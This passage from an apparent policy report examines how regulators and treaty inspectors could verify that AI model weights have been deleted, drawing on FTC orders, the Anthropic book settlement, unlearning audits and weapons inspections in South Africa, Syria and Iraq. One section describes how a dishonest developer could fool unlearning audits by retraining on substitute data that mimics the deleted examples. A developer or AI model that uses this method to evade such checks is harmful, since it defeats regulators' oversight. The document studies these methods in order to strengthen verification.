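| Required inspection of systems | None | None | None |

The FTC can require better evidence than a manager's sworn statement. Its order required Rite Aid to hire independent assessors to examine its information security every two years, and their findings could not rely primarily on what managers told them. For the deletion, however, the order required only a sworn statement from a manager. The order also allowed the FTC to use civil discovery, which can include inspecting premises and electronic files, but there is no public sign that the agency used it to check the deletion. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the 20-year order.

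### Clarifai and a more cautious FTC

In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring Gravy Analytics, which sold location data, to delete past data and products made from it. The agency has since become warier of requiring deletion. In March 2026 it settled, without a fine, with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though still possible.

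Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them anyway. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), the company gave the FTC a certification on April 7 that the photo data was gone. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a critic of the settlement, that it had deleted the models too. The certification to the FTC may therefore not have covered the models, a gap like the one in Cambridge Analytica's first email.

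Knowingly making a false statement to the FTC about a matter like this is a federal crime. The same law covers fewer statements to Congress and might not apply to a reply to one member's office. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company may well have deleted everything, but its statement about the models appears to have weaker legal backing than its statement about the photos, even though models are harder to recognise and probably worth more than old photos.

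An order can also end early. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order* describes how the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled a year-old order against an AI writing company in December 2025. That order did not involve deletion, but the FTC could also cancel a deletion order that depends on 20 years of reporting.

### South Korea, Europe and California

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for a purchase. Alipay had built the model for Apple using data from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. The regulator found that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent. It fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

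The two fined companies do a lot of business in South Korea, which gives the Korean regulator some influence over them. But the model belonged to Alipay, whose main operations are abroad. If Alipay had kept a copy on a server in China, the regulator could not have sent its officers there to look for it.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets regulators demand access to a company's premises and equipment. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, said they could order a company to erase an unlawfully used dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. But the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and the opinion treats a model as anonymous if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. A company may therefore try to keep its model by proving that it is anonymous.

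The EDPB also coordinated a review of how organisations handle requests to erase personal data. Thirty-two authorities took part during 2025, many of them using questionnaires. The final report listed backups among the recurring difficulties, which is consistent with the delays of up to six months in cloud providers' deletion schedules. A questionnaire can show that an organisation has no procedure for its backups, but it can't show whether a backup still contains a particular file.

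From 2028, California's Delete Act will require each registered data broker to hire an independent auditor every three years. Data brokers are businesses that sell information about people they don't deal with directly. The Act lets residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers at once. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data. The penalty is $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for a month would cost a broker about $6 million.

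Those auditors will have an easier job than someone looking for a model, because they can search the broker's databases for names on the list of requests. A broker also makes money by selling its records, so a person who asked for deletion might later turn up in a file a customer bought. A developer, however, can use a secret model for its own research without ever selling access to it.

### Destroying the books but keeping the model

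A court settlement can require a company to destroy training data without requiring it to delete the models trained on that data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. In June of that year, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

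The settlement gives Anthropic 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, and to certify in writing that it has done so. It can keep files it has a legal duty to preserve, such as evidence for other lawsuits. The terms don't require it to destroy any Claude model or to have outsiders examine its storage.

A leftover copy would be a small problem for the authors, because the same books remain available from other pirate sites and the authors received about $3,000 per book. A government trying to remove a dangerous model would not be reassured to learn that copies were available elsewhere, and a payment would be a poor substitute for deletion.

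### Checking whether a model has forgotten

A company may also offer machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain data from a model and keeping the rest. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights instead.

An auditor checks unlearning by examining the model to see whether the data still affects it. This doesn't work for deletion, which leaves the auditor no model to test, so the question is whether a copy exists somewhere else. After successful unlearning, the company still has to delete the old weights.

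The most widely studied test is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour on a record to guess whether the record was in its training data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, warn that a clean result may only mean that the test was weak. In their example, an auditor checks 1,000 records with a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. One false alarm is likely even if the model retains no trace of anyone's data. Three or more would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the auditor could easily mistake real traces of two or three people for false alarms. The EDPB similarly said in Opinion 28/2024 that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

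Brännvall and colleagues also describe a conflict between deleting data and testing a model. The clearest way to find out whether a model depends on someone's records is to compare it with a model trained without those records. Nobody can repeat that comparison once the company has deleted the original training data, so a regulator that wants both the test and the deletion should test the model first.

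All these tests are harder when the company is trying to cheat. Researchers have proposed that people add a hidden pattern to some of their own data that would teach the model an odd response. If the response persisted after the company claimed to have removed the data, the claim would be false. The company could also keep a log of its retraining so that an auditor can rerun some of the steps.

Binchi Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a dishonest company could pass both checks. One of their methods retrains the model without the deleted data, but picks examples from the remaining data that change the weights in almost the same way as the deleted examples did. The odd response disappears because the marked data is gone. Every step in the log is genuine, so rerunning the steps reveals nothing wrong, yet the model keeps much of what it learned from the deleted data. An auditor could make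 this harder by choosing the order of the examples at random, but would have to be involved before the retraining began.

### Which parts would work between rival states?

These orders depend on people being afraid to lie. An executive who has to swear that a model has been deleted may ask the engineers for proof before signing, and their replies become records that an investigator could later obtain. An employee who knows that the statement is false can report it. A former employee and the company's own emails did the most to discredit Cambridge Analytica's assurances of deletion, and the seized machines added details.

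The lack of public reports that companies have broken the FTC's model deletion orders is weak evidence that the orders work. No order required anyone to look for surviving copies, and at least one company had already replaced its model. The developer of a frontier model would have far more to gain by keeping a copy. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with a possible $19 million a year in penalties. A deletion order would need much larger fines, prison terms for individuals, or both to deter the developer from keeping a copy.

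A sworn statement loses most of its value between rival states. An official who lied on their government's instructions would have no reason to fear prosecution at home, and the other state could not arrest them. An engineer who revealed a hidden copy might be charged with treason instead of rewarded.

A detailed written declaration would still be useful, because if a state listed each copy, where it was and when it was destroyed, a single document or defector could prove part of the list false. The wording should rule out a reply like Cambridge Analytica's first one. Cloud companies in third countries could be asked to confirm separately what they had held and deleted, much as Rite Aid had to ask its partners. They might be more willing than the developer's own government to admit that a copy was missing from the list.

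The FTC's rule for security assessors would also work in a treaty, because it doesn't depend on a court. A treaty could bar any finding of deletion that relies mainly on the word of the state that did the deleting. Inspectors would then need their own access to machines, logs and staff, and both governments would have to agree to that access before anyone deleted anything.

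## How have inspectors verified the destruction of physical weapons?

Rival governments have agreed to this kind of access before, for missiles, poison gas and nuclear material. Inspectors have been much better at confirming that declared weapons no longer exist than at confirming that governments declared everything they had.

### The usual sequence

Inspection usually starts with a baseline declaration, in which a state lists its weapons, storage sites and production plants. Inspectors visit the listed sites and compare what they find with the list. They tag each weapon or record its serial number, so that the state can't show them the same one twice or swap in a dummy. Then they watch the state cut up, burn or crush the weapons. These steps check whether the list is correct but not whether it is complete, so a state that had left a warehouse off its list could still pass them all.

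To check whether a state has declared all its weapons, inspectors estimate how many it ever produced, using factory logs, raw material purchases and production waste. If a plant made 500 shells and the state declared 450, inspectors need an explanation for the other 50. They also keep monitoring after the destruction, and many treaties give them some right to visit undeclared sites.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) credits new ways of verifying missiles with making the treaty possible. American inspectors also watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory, where they could check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. In 1990, however, East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of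 a banned type that the Soviet Union had supplied and never listed. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have declared and destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, verified the last of this destruction in 2023. In *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, Britain's representative, Roper, welcomed "the destruction of all declared chemical weapon stockpiles", a careful phrase that does not cover undeclared ones. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

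### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa's government secretly built nuclear devices and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. In September 1991 it signed a safeguards agreement, which allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check a country's nuclear material, but it said nothing about the devices until President F. W. de Klerk revealed them on March 24, 1993. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) lists six devices, while *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) lists seven, the seventh of which was unfinished.

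By the time of the speech, inspectors had been working in the country for more than a year. Four days after South Africa signed the agreement, the IAEA (1991) passed a resolution asking its head to "verify the completeness of the inventory" of the country's nuclear sites and material. Stumpf (1995), of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, calls this work the "completeness investigation".

It relied on the fact that nobody can copy uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that South Africa's bombs needed. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less, but it doesn't create or destroy any. Apart from a little that sticks to the equipment, whatever went in has to be in the product or the waste. If a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and puts out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste,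 and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

missing uranium-235 = F·x_F − P·x_P − W·x_W

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235. Its owner declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90 percent, which contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 99.7 tonnes are waste, which a laboratory measures at 0.442 percent uranium-235, or about 441 kilograms, so the figures account for all the uranium-235. But if the true figure for the waste were 0.417 percent, the measurement error of 0.025 percentage points would hide 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The more uranium a plant has processed, the more uranium-235 the same error can hide.

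In South Africa, the uranium-235 figures did not at first add up for the pilot plant that had made the material for the bombs. The IAEA's *The Agency's Verification Activities in South Africa* (1993) describes this as an "apparent discrepancy". It could have meant that someone had hidden highly enriched uranium, or only that the plant had measured its waste poorly because nobody had a use for it. The inspectors went through thousands of the plant's operating records to work out what it could have produced, allowing for breakdowns, including one in 1979 that stopped the production of highly enriched uranium for about two years. A state might invent such a breakdown to hide some of its output, so it helped that the inspectors had records made at the time.

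The inspectors were fortunate that the records still existed. The IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* (1992) notes that some went back to the 1970s, although the agency's rules require a country to keep them for only five years.

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and asked it to assess the former weapons programme as well, according to von Baeckmann and colleagues. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) reports that South Africa invited the inspectors to all the programme's sites and offered them access anywhere and at any time, within reason. Nobody from outside had watched the dismantling, but its most important product, the uranium, was still there, so inspectors could weigh it and compare the amount with what had gone into the devices.

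According to a 1993 briefing, archived as *South Africa* (2023), the South African government claimed to have already destroyed every component of the programme, "including drawings and computer software". The inspectors could ask the engineers about the drawings and look for leftovers, but they had no balance equation for calculating how many copies had once existed. The designs were the part of the programme most like a model's weights, and the agency had the least evidence for their destruction.

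In 1992 the agency said only that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. In its 1993 report, it said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's uranium-235 figures were consistent with one another. It did not say in either year that the inventory was complete. In effect, it was saying that any hidden amount of uranium would have to be small enough to fall within the measurement errors. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, adds that checks on the country's production of low-enriched uranium continued after the 1993 report.

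The conclusion about South Africa has held up well. No hidden device has come to light in more than 30 years, although the government that took over in 1994 had good reason to expose its predecessor. South Africa also badly wanted to be believed, so it opened its sites and files to inspectors. Iraq also destroyed weapons without witnesses, and it had far more trouble convincing others that it had done so.

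### Syria's unfinished list

Syria followed the usual steps in order, but its declaration was false. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Ships took its declared chemicals abroad in 2014. The operation succeeded as a test of correctness, since the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all of those chemicals and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared have been destroyed.

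In 2017, however, the Syrian government attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin. It had either kept some of its stock or made more. The OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. By May 2026 it had resolved seven and still could not call the declaration "accurate and complete".

Most of the progress came after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in and helped them. Besides the 26 sites that Assad's government had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 sites and concluded that at least four might belong on the declaration. Inspectors could easily find more among the remaining sites, although they presumably started with the most suspicious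 ones.

In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in Syria. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. By then, Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW had also interviewed former weapons experts and sampled rotting, buried barrels. The samples contained chemical warfare agents, even though the barrels had last been used years earlier.

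Inspectors in Syria still faced problems even with the government's help. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. War in the region forced inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026. Israel had also bombed suspected stocks after Assad's fall, and an air strike can destroy evidence of what a building held along with the weapons. An OPCW (2026) report from March describes a full reassessment of the programme, with a new inventory.

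The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September, reports that Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions. It also reports that the OPCW's governing council restored Syria's treaty rights in July and that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction inspectors had verified since 2014. The bombs fell under the treaty's category three, which ThePrint explains as unfilled munitions and related equipment.

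On November 24 the OPCW's new head cited "important progress" in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two days later the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff that he doesn't believe "we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

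For more than a decade, the OPCW could tell that Syria's list of chemical weapons was wrong but couldn't correct it. It got access to the files and people it needed only after a revolution. A verifier looking for a hidden model would be in a worse position, because it might have no reason to doubt the list it was given.

### Weapons and weights compared

The table compares South Africa's bombs and Syria's chemical weapons with the imaginary trillion-weight model.

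| | Nuclear device | Chemical weapons | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a duplicate | Tens of kilograms more of highly enriched uranium | More raw chemicals, more munitions and time in a plant | The price of a portable drive |
| Bulk | About a tonne for each of South Africa's devices | Hundreds of tonnes of chemicals for a large stockpile | One terabyte, or 144 gigabytes compressed |
| Physical signature | Radiation, and traces of uranium in dust | Residues in soil and containers | None that sets the drive apart from any other |
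| Production bottleneck | Enrichment, for every device | Raw chemicals and a plant, for every batch | Training chips, for the first copy only |
| Decay | Negligible for the uranium | Some agents break down within months or years | None if someone moves the file to a new drive now and then, though newer models may overtake it |
| Records | Plant logs and uranium accounts | Purchase, production and military records | Training and access logs, if the developer kept them |

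The row on production matters most. A developer goes through the production bottleneck once and can then copy the weights, while a state that wants a second bomb has to go through it again, leaving a second set of records and waste.

### Which steps carry over

A developer can make a baseline declaration much as a state does, though the imaginary developer could list only about a third of its copies from its own records. Inspectors can also watch the developer shred or wipe the listed drives. They may do better at this than arms inspectors, because wiping a server takes hours, while destroying the world's declared chemical weapons took more than 25 years.

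Tagging only partly works for model weights. Inspectors can put a numbered seal on a drive but not on a file. A hash can't identify an individual copy the way a serial number identifies a missile, because every exact copy of a model has the same hash.

A treaty could give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites, but they would still need to know where to go and what to look for. Satellites can photograph a missile base, and a swab of dust can reveal that someone once handled enriched uranium in a room. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recounts how events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea in the 1990s led the IAEA to develop a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information about a country's nuclear work. The same access would help much less with weights, because a swab of an office would not reveal that someone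 had kept a drive there and then taken it home.

### Counting chips as if they were uranium

The check against production has a fairly good counterpart in AI, but it counts models, not copies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 IAEA tools. A nuclear facility sends the agency an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency compares with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential list of a data centre's hardware, including chips, memory and storage. She rates it as hard to achieve for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

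Harack and colleagues also focus on chips because they consider physical things easier to control than data or algorithms. They judge that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

With a reliable list of chips, an auditor could draw up something like a uranium balance, in which the unexplained remainder limits what a developer could be hiding. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips for a year, or 7.3 million chip-days. Training the imaginary model on 16,000 chips for 90 days used 1.44 million. The developer shows that it used 5 million to answer users and 500,000 for other research, and says that its chips were idle or under repair for the remaining 360,000. If it is lying about the idle time, it could have used those chip-days to train a secret model, but with only a quarter of the computing that the declared model needed.

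The limit holds only if the list of chips is complete, so the auditor would also want sales records from the chipmakers. The list would have to cover small sites too. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.

A perfect balance would be very useful because it would show the auditor which large models the developer had trained, including any left off its declaration. But copying a file uses practically no chip time. If an engineer added one copy to the 1,383 held by the imaginary developer and its partners, no figure in the balance would change.

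The balance could be more useful after a deletion, for checking that nobody is training the model again, but this assurance would weaken as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, which is the low end of the estimates, the 360,000 unexplained chip-days would be enough after about 15 months to train a model as capable as the deleted one.

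## What happened when Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses?

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the banned missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons it had been hiding from UN inspectors. It then lied for years about which weapons it had had. Inspectors were still trying to work out what had been destroyed when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of these weapons in 1991.

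South Africa had also dismantled its bombs without witnesses, but it could still show inspectors the uranium and years of plant records. Iraq had mostly complied with the demand to disarm, but in a way that nobody could check. A company that deletes a model before the inspectors arrive would be in much the same position as Iraq.

### What the Security Council ordered

On April 3, 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The requirement also covered components, stocks and factories. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held, and economic sanctions would continue until it had disarmed.

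The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect everything except the nuclear programme, which went to the IAEA. The *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains UNSCOM's last full accounts, describes a system in which Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and Iraq would then destroy the weapons under supervision.

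According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), no international inspection system existed in 1991 for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors still had strong rights. They could visit any site without notice, interview staff, copy records, take samples and photograph the country from the air. Foreign inspectors checking that a model had been deleted would probably have weaker rights.

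### What Iraq did instead

Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and hid another 85, about two-thirds of its force. According to an UNSCOM account republished by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq also held back more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraqi officials later said they had kept the weapons for about two months because they thought the country's existence was at stake.

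In early July Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered the hidden weapons destroyed. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) records Iraq's explanation that the weapons would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". Soldiers blew up missiles and bombs in the desert, foundries melted down parts, and workers poured chemicals onto the ground. By its own later account, however, Iraq kept five missile launchers until October 1991 and important tools for making missile engines until the spring of 1992. It also kept its main biological weapons factory and disguised it as a civilian plant.

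In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons. It denied having had any biological weapons programme until July 1, 1995, when it admitted to the programme but still denied having made weapons. That August, Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents, and gave UNSCOM boxes of documents from his chicken farm.

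In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded", because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". The explanation is hard to believe, because Iraq had accepted Resolution 687 three months before the destruction. The letter also conflicts with an inventory of destroyed missiles that Iraq handed over in 1995. But many records do seem to have been missing, and Iraq said it had destroyed the biological programme's documents along with the weapons.

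### Rebuilding the list from fragments

UNSCOM tried to work out what Iraq had owned and subtract everything it had fired, lost or destroyed. Foreign suppliers provided delivery records for some items, but other suppliers never replied. Inspectors dug up destruction sites, counted the pieces and sent samples to laboratories. They also interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, some of whom officials had coached.

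Old aerial photographs were one of the best checks. Iraq said it had destroyed several launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. Its officials showed inspectors the exact spots, and UNSCOM marked them with crosses large enough to see from the air. Analysts compared these spots with photographs from July and found no sign of destruction. Iraq then changed the date to October. Another photograph, taken on the day Iraq said it had destroyed 15 warheads at a site, showed none there.

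Even the fragments were not fully reliable, because UNSCOM found that Iraq had added, moved and removed pieces of destroyed weapons at some sites. The documents from the chicken farm ran to more than a million pages, but only about 200 documents concerned biological weapons, and many of those were reprints from foreign journals.

The lack of witnesses made it harder to account for Iraq's chemical munitions. Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had 127,941 of them, filled and empty.

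| What happened to the munitions, according to Iraq | Declared | Accepted by UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the war, and inspectors could check them | 56,281 | Essentially all |
| Destroyed by bombing in the war | 41,998 | About 34,000 (81%) |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq | 29,662 | About 13,660 (46%) |

How much inspectors could verify afterward depended largely on how Iraq had destroyed the weapons. Explosives leave pieces that inspectors can count, at least roughly. But Iraq said it had melted 15,000 empty rockets, and it could show only metal ingots, which UNSCOM did not accept as adequate proof.

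### The missiles

UNSCOM did best with the Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq had modified to fly about 650 kilometres. Iraq said it had imported 819. The supplier confirmed the deliveries and provided the engines' serial numbers, so inspectors had a firm starting total.

| How Iraq said it had used the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 |
| War with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
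| Tests and experiments | 69 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly | 85 |
| **Total** | **819** |

In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains of the secretly destroyed missiles and identified engines from 83 of the 85. In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819. A missile engine is large, has a number stamped on it and partly survives an explosion, and Iraq couldn't easily make another.

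The rest of the missile account was weaker. Inspectors found no trace of seven Iraqi-built missiles that Iraq called training models. About 50 warheads were missing from the excavated remains, and Iraq had no documents showing that it had destroyed 544 tonnes of fuel and oxidiser. In 2003 UNMOVIC questioned Iraq's claim to have used 14 Scuds as targets in an anti-missile project, because they were valuable weapons at the time. It concluded that Iraq might have kept some.

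Even the total of 819 was less exact than it looked. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons, found that officials had based Iraq's declaration on the memories of more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, without matching serial numbers. The count reported to be Iraq's most accurate was 816. Some of the discrepancies that inspectors pursued for years may therefore have been honest mistakes, which were very hard to distinguish from lies.

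### The nerve agent

VX is an oily liquid and one of the most toxic nerve agents known. Iraq said it had made 3.9 tonnes in all, that the quality was poor, and that it had never put VX into weapons for use. It said it had poured the last 1.5 tonnes onto the ground in 1991.

Inspectors took soil from the dump site and found a chemical that VX breaks down into and another used to stabilise VX. Somebody had evidently dumped VX there, but UNSCOM could not tell from the samples how much, and wrote that "a quantified assessment is not possible". It did account for 153 of the 157 tonnes of phosphorus pentasulphide, a VX ingredient, that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. It found only traces of another ingredient in the ground.

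Experts meeting in February 1998 estimated that Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before the war. That was an estimate of capacity, and nobody had evidence that Iraq had made that much. But the gap between 3.9 and 100 tonnes limited what inspectors could rule out, much as unexplained chip time limits what an auditor can rule out about secret training.

A few months later a laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads, which Iraq had said never held any chemical agent. Iraq disputed the finding. In a second round of tests, one laboratory reported a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or possibly from a detergent, and two others found no such chemical. Experts who met that October still concluded that the results conflicted with Iraq's account.

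In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure how much VX it had dumped. UNMOVIC doubted that the margin of error would be small enough and said the amount dumped was no longer the main question. It wanted to know whether Iraq had learned to make VX pure enough to store, because measuring one dumped batch would provide no information about any other.

### The bombs and the growth media

Iraq said it had filled 157 R-400 aerial bombs with biological agents and then destroyed them all. By 1998 UNSCOM had found the remains of at most 60. Unexploded bombs had stopped the digging at the main site. Iraq had also changed its declared production of R-400s from 1,200 to 1,550, so inspectors had no reliable total for calculating how many were missing.

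Iraq resumed digging in February 2003. By March 3 it had recovered eight whole bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments. Some had the black stripe or the inner coating that marked a biological bomb. But biological and chemical R-400 bombs had identical base plates, so UNMOVIC thought that even a full excavation would probably not establish how many biological bombs Iraq had destroyed. A photograph showed biological bombs at an airbase in October 1991, at least two months after Iraq said it had destroyed the last of them.

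Inspectors could also check Iraq's account against its imports of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had imported far more than its small civilian industry could use, and in 1995 UNSCOM used those imports to force Iraq's first admission of a biological programme. In principle, inspectors could subtract the media Iraq had used for other purposes and calculate how much agent it had made with the rest.

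UNMOVIC tried to estimate how much anthrax Iraq had left after filling its weapons. Iraq said it had produced about 8,400 litres and had some 3,400 left. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq's total stock of biological agents was 7,000 litres larger than declared, and thought the extra was most likely anthrax. Iraq's known fermenters could have produced that much in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. Adding the extra 7,000 litres to the declared 3,400 gave a total of roughly 10,000 litres.

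Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax at the factory in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC found this implausible because Iraq was cleaning the factory at the time in case inspectors came. It wrote of a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to admit it. UNMOVIC was probably right that Iraq's story was false, but apparently wrong to infer that the anthrax had survived.

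### Who has to prove what?

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had disarmed. Iraqi officials told the inspectors who replaced UNSCOM that they should presume Iraq innocent. In *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations*, a 2002 account of its chemical disarmament, Iraq said it had been keen to cooperate since 1991.

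Iraq reasonably argued that it could not produce weapons that no longer existed, and that no document could prove that nothing was hidden somewhere in a large country. Some of its accounts had turned out to be true. New evidence could also make its position worse. In 1998, Iraqi officials took an air force record of the chemical bombs dropped on Iran from an inspector's hands. When Iraq finally handed it over, the record listed about 6,500 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared, so inspectors added roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent to the amount unaccounted for. Iraq said the record left out three airbases whose files had been lost.

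UNSCOM replied that the resolution required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify. If the inspectors had to prove that weapons existed, the risk of a serious mistake would be high, because Iraq controlled the most important information. Iraq had also said many times that documents did not exist, and then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them.

UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, took the same view. Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had previously led the IAEA. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) accepted that a court might acquit someone accused of having illegal weapons if there was too little evidence. But he argued that a state that had used such weapons needed to offer "solid evidence" before others could be confident that it had none. Inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq was unable to prove a negative.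 As evidence, he suggested budgets, letters of credit, production and transport records, and interviews free of intimidation.

Blix's rule is sensible for a state that still has its weapons, because the state can hand them over. It also encourages states to keep good records. But once Iraq had melted its rockets and burned its files, perhaps no honest answer could have satisfied the inspectors. Iraq had also lied several times that its disclosures were full and final, so the inspectors had little reason to believe it when later disclosures were closer to the truth.

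### "Unaccounted for"

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned on November 27, 2002. By January 8 they had carried out 150 inspections at 127 sites and found no "smoking gun". By early March they had found 18 empty chemical rocket warheads, some with Iraq's help, and no underground weapons factories. They had detected no banned chemical or biological activity from the years without inspections. But they found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than 150 kilometres, and on March 1 Iraq began destroying those missiles under supervision.

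On March 6 UNMOVIC still listed 29 groups of unresolved questions. Most concerned items that inspectors called "unaccounted for". The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, explains that UNSCOM used this phrase when documents or physical remains were missing, when nobody could measure the remains, or when Iraq's records conflicted. An item could be unaccounted for whether or not it still existed. Blix (2003) told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* that UNSCOM's last report and a related one do not contend that weapons remain in Iraq, "but nor do they exclude that possibility".

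Several governments went much further. In August 2002 the US vice president, Dick Cheney, said there was no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American officials often supported such claims by citing the quantities UNSCOM could not account for, as if Iraq must still have them. UNMOVIC mostly avoided this inference, though its presumption about anthrax came close.

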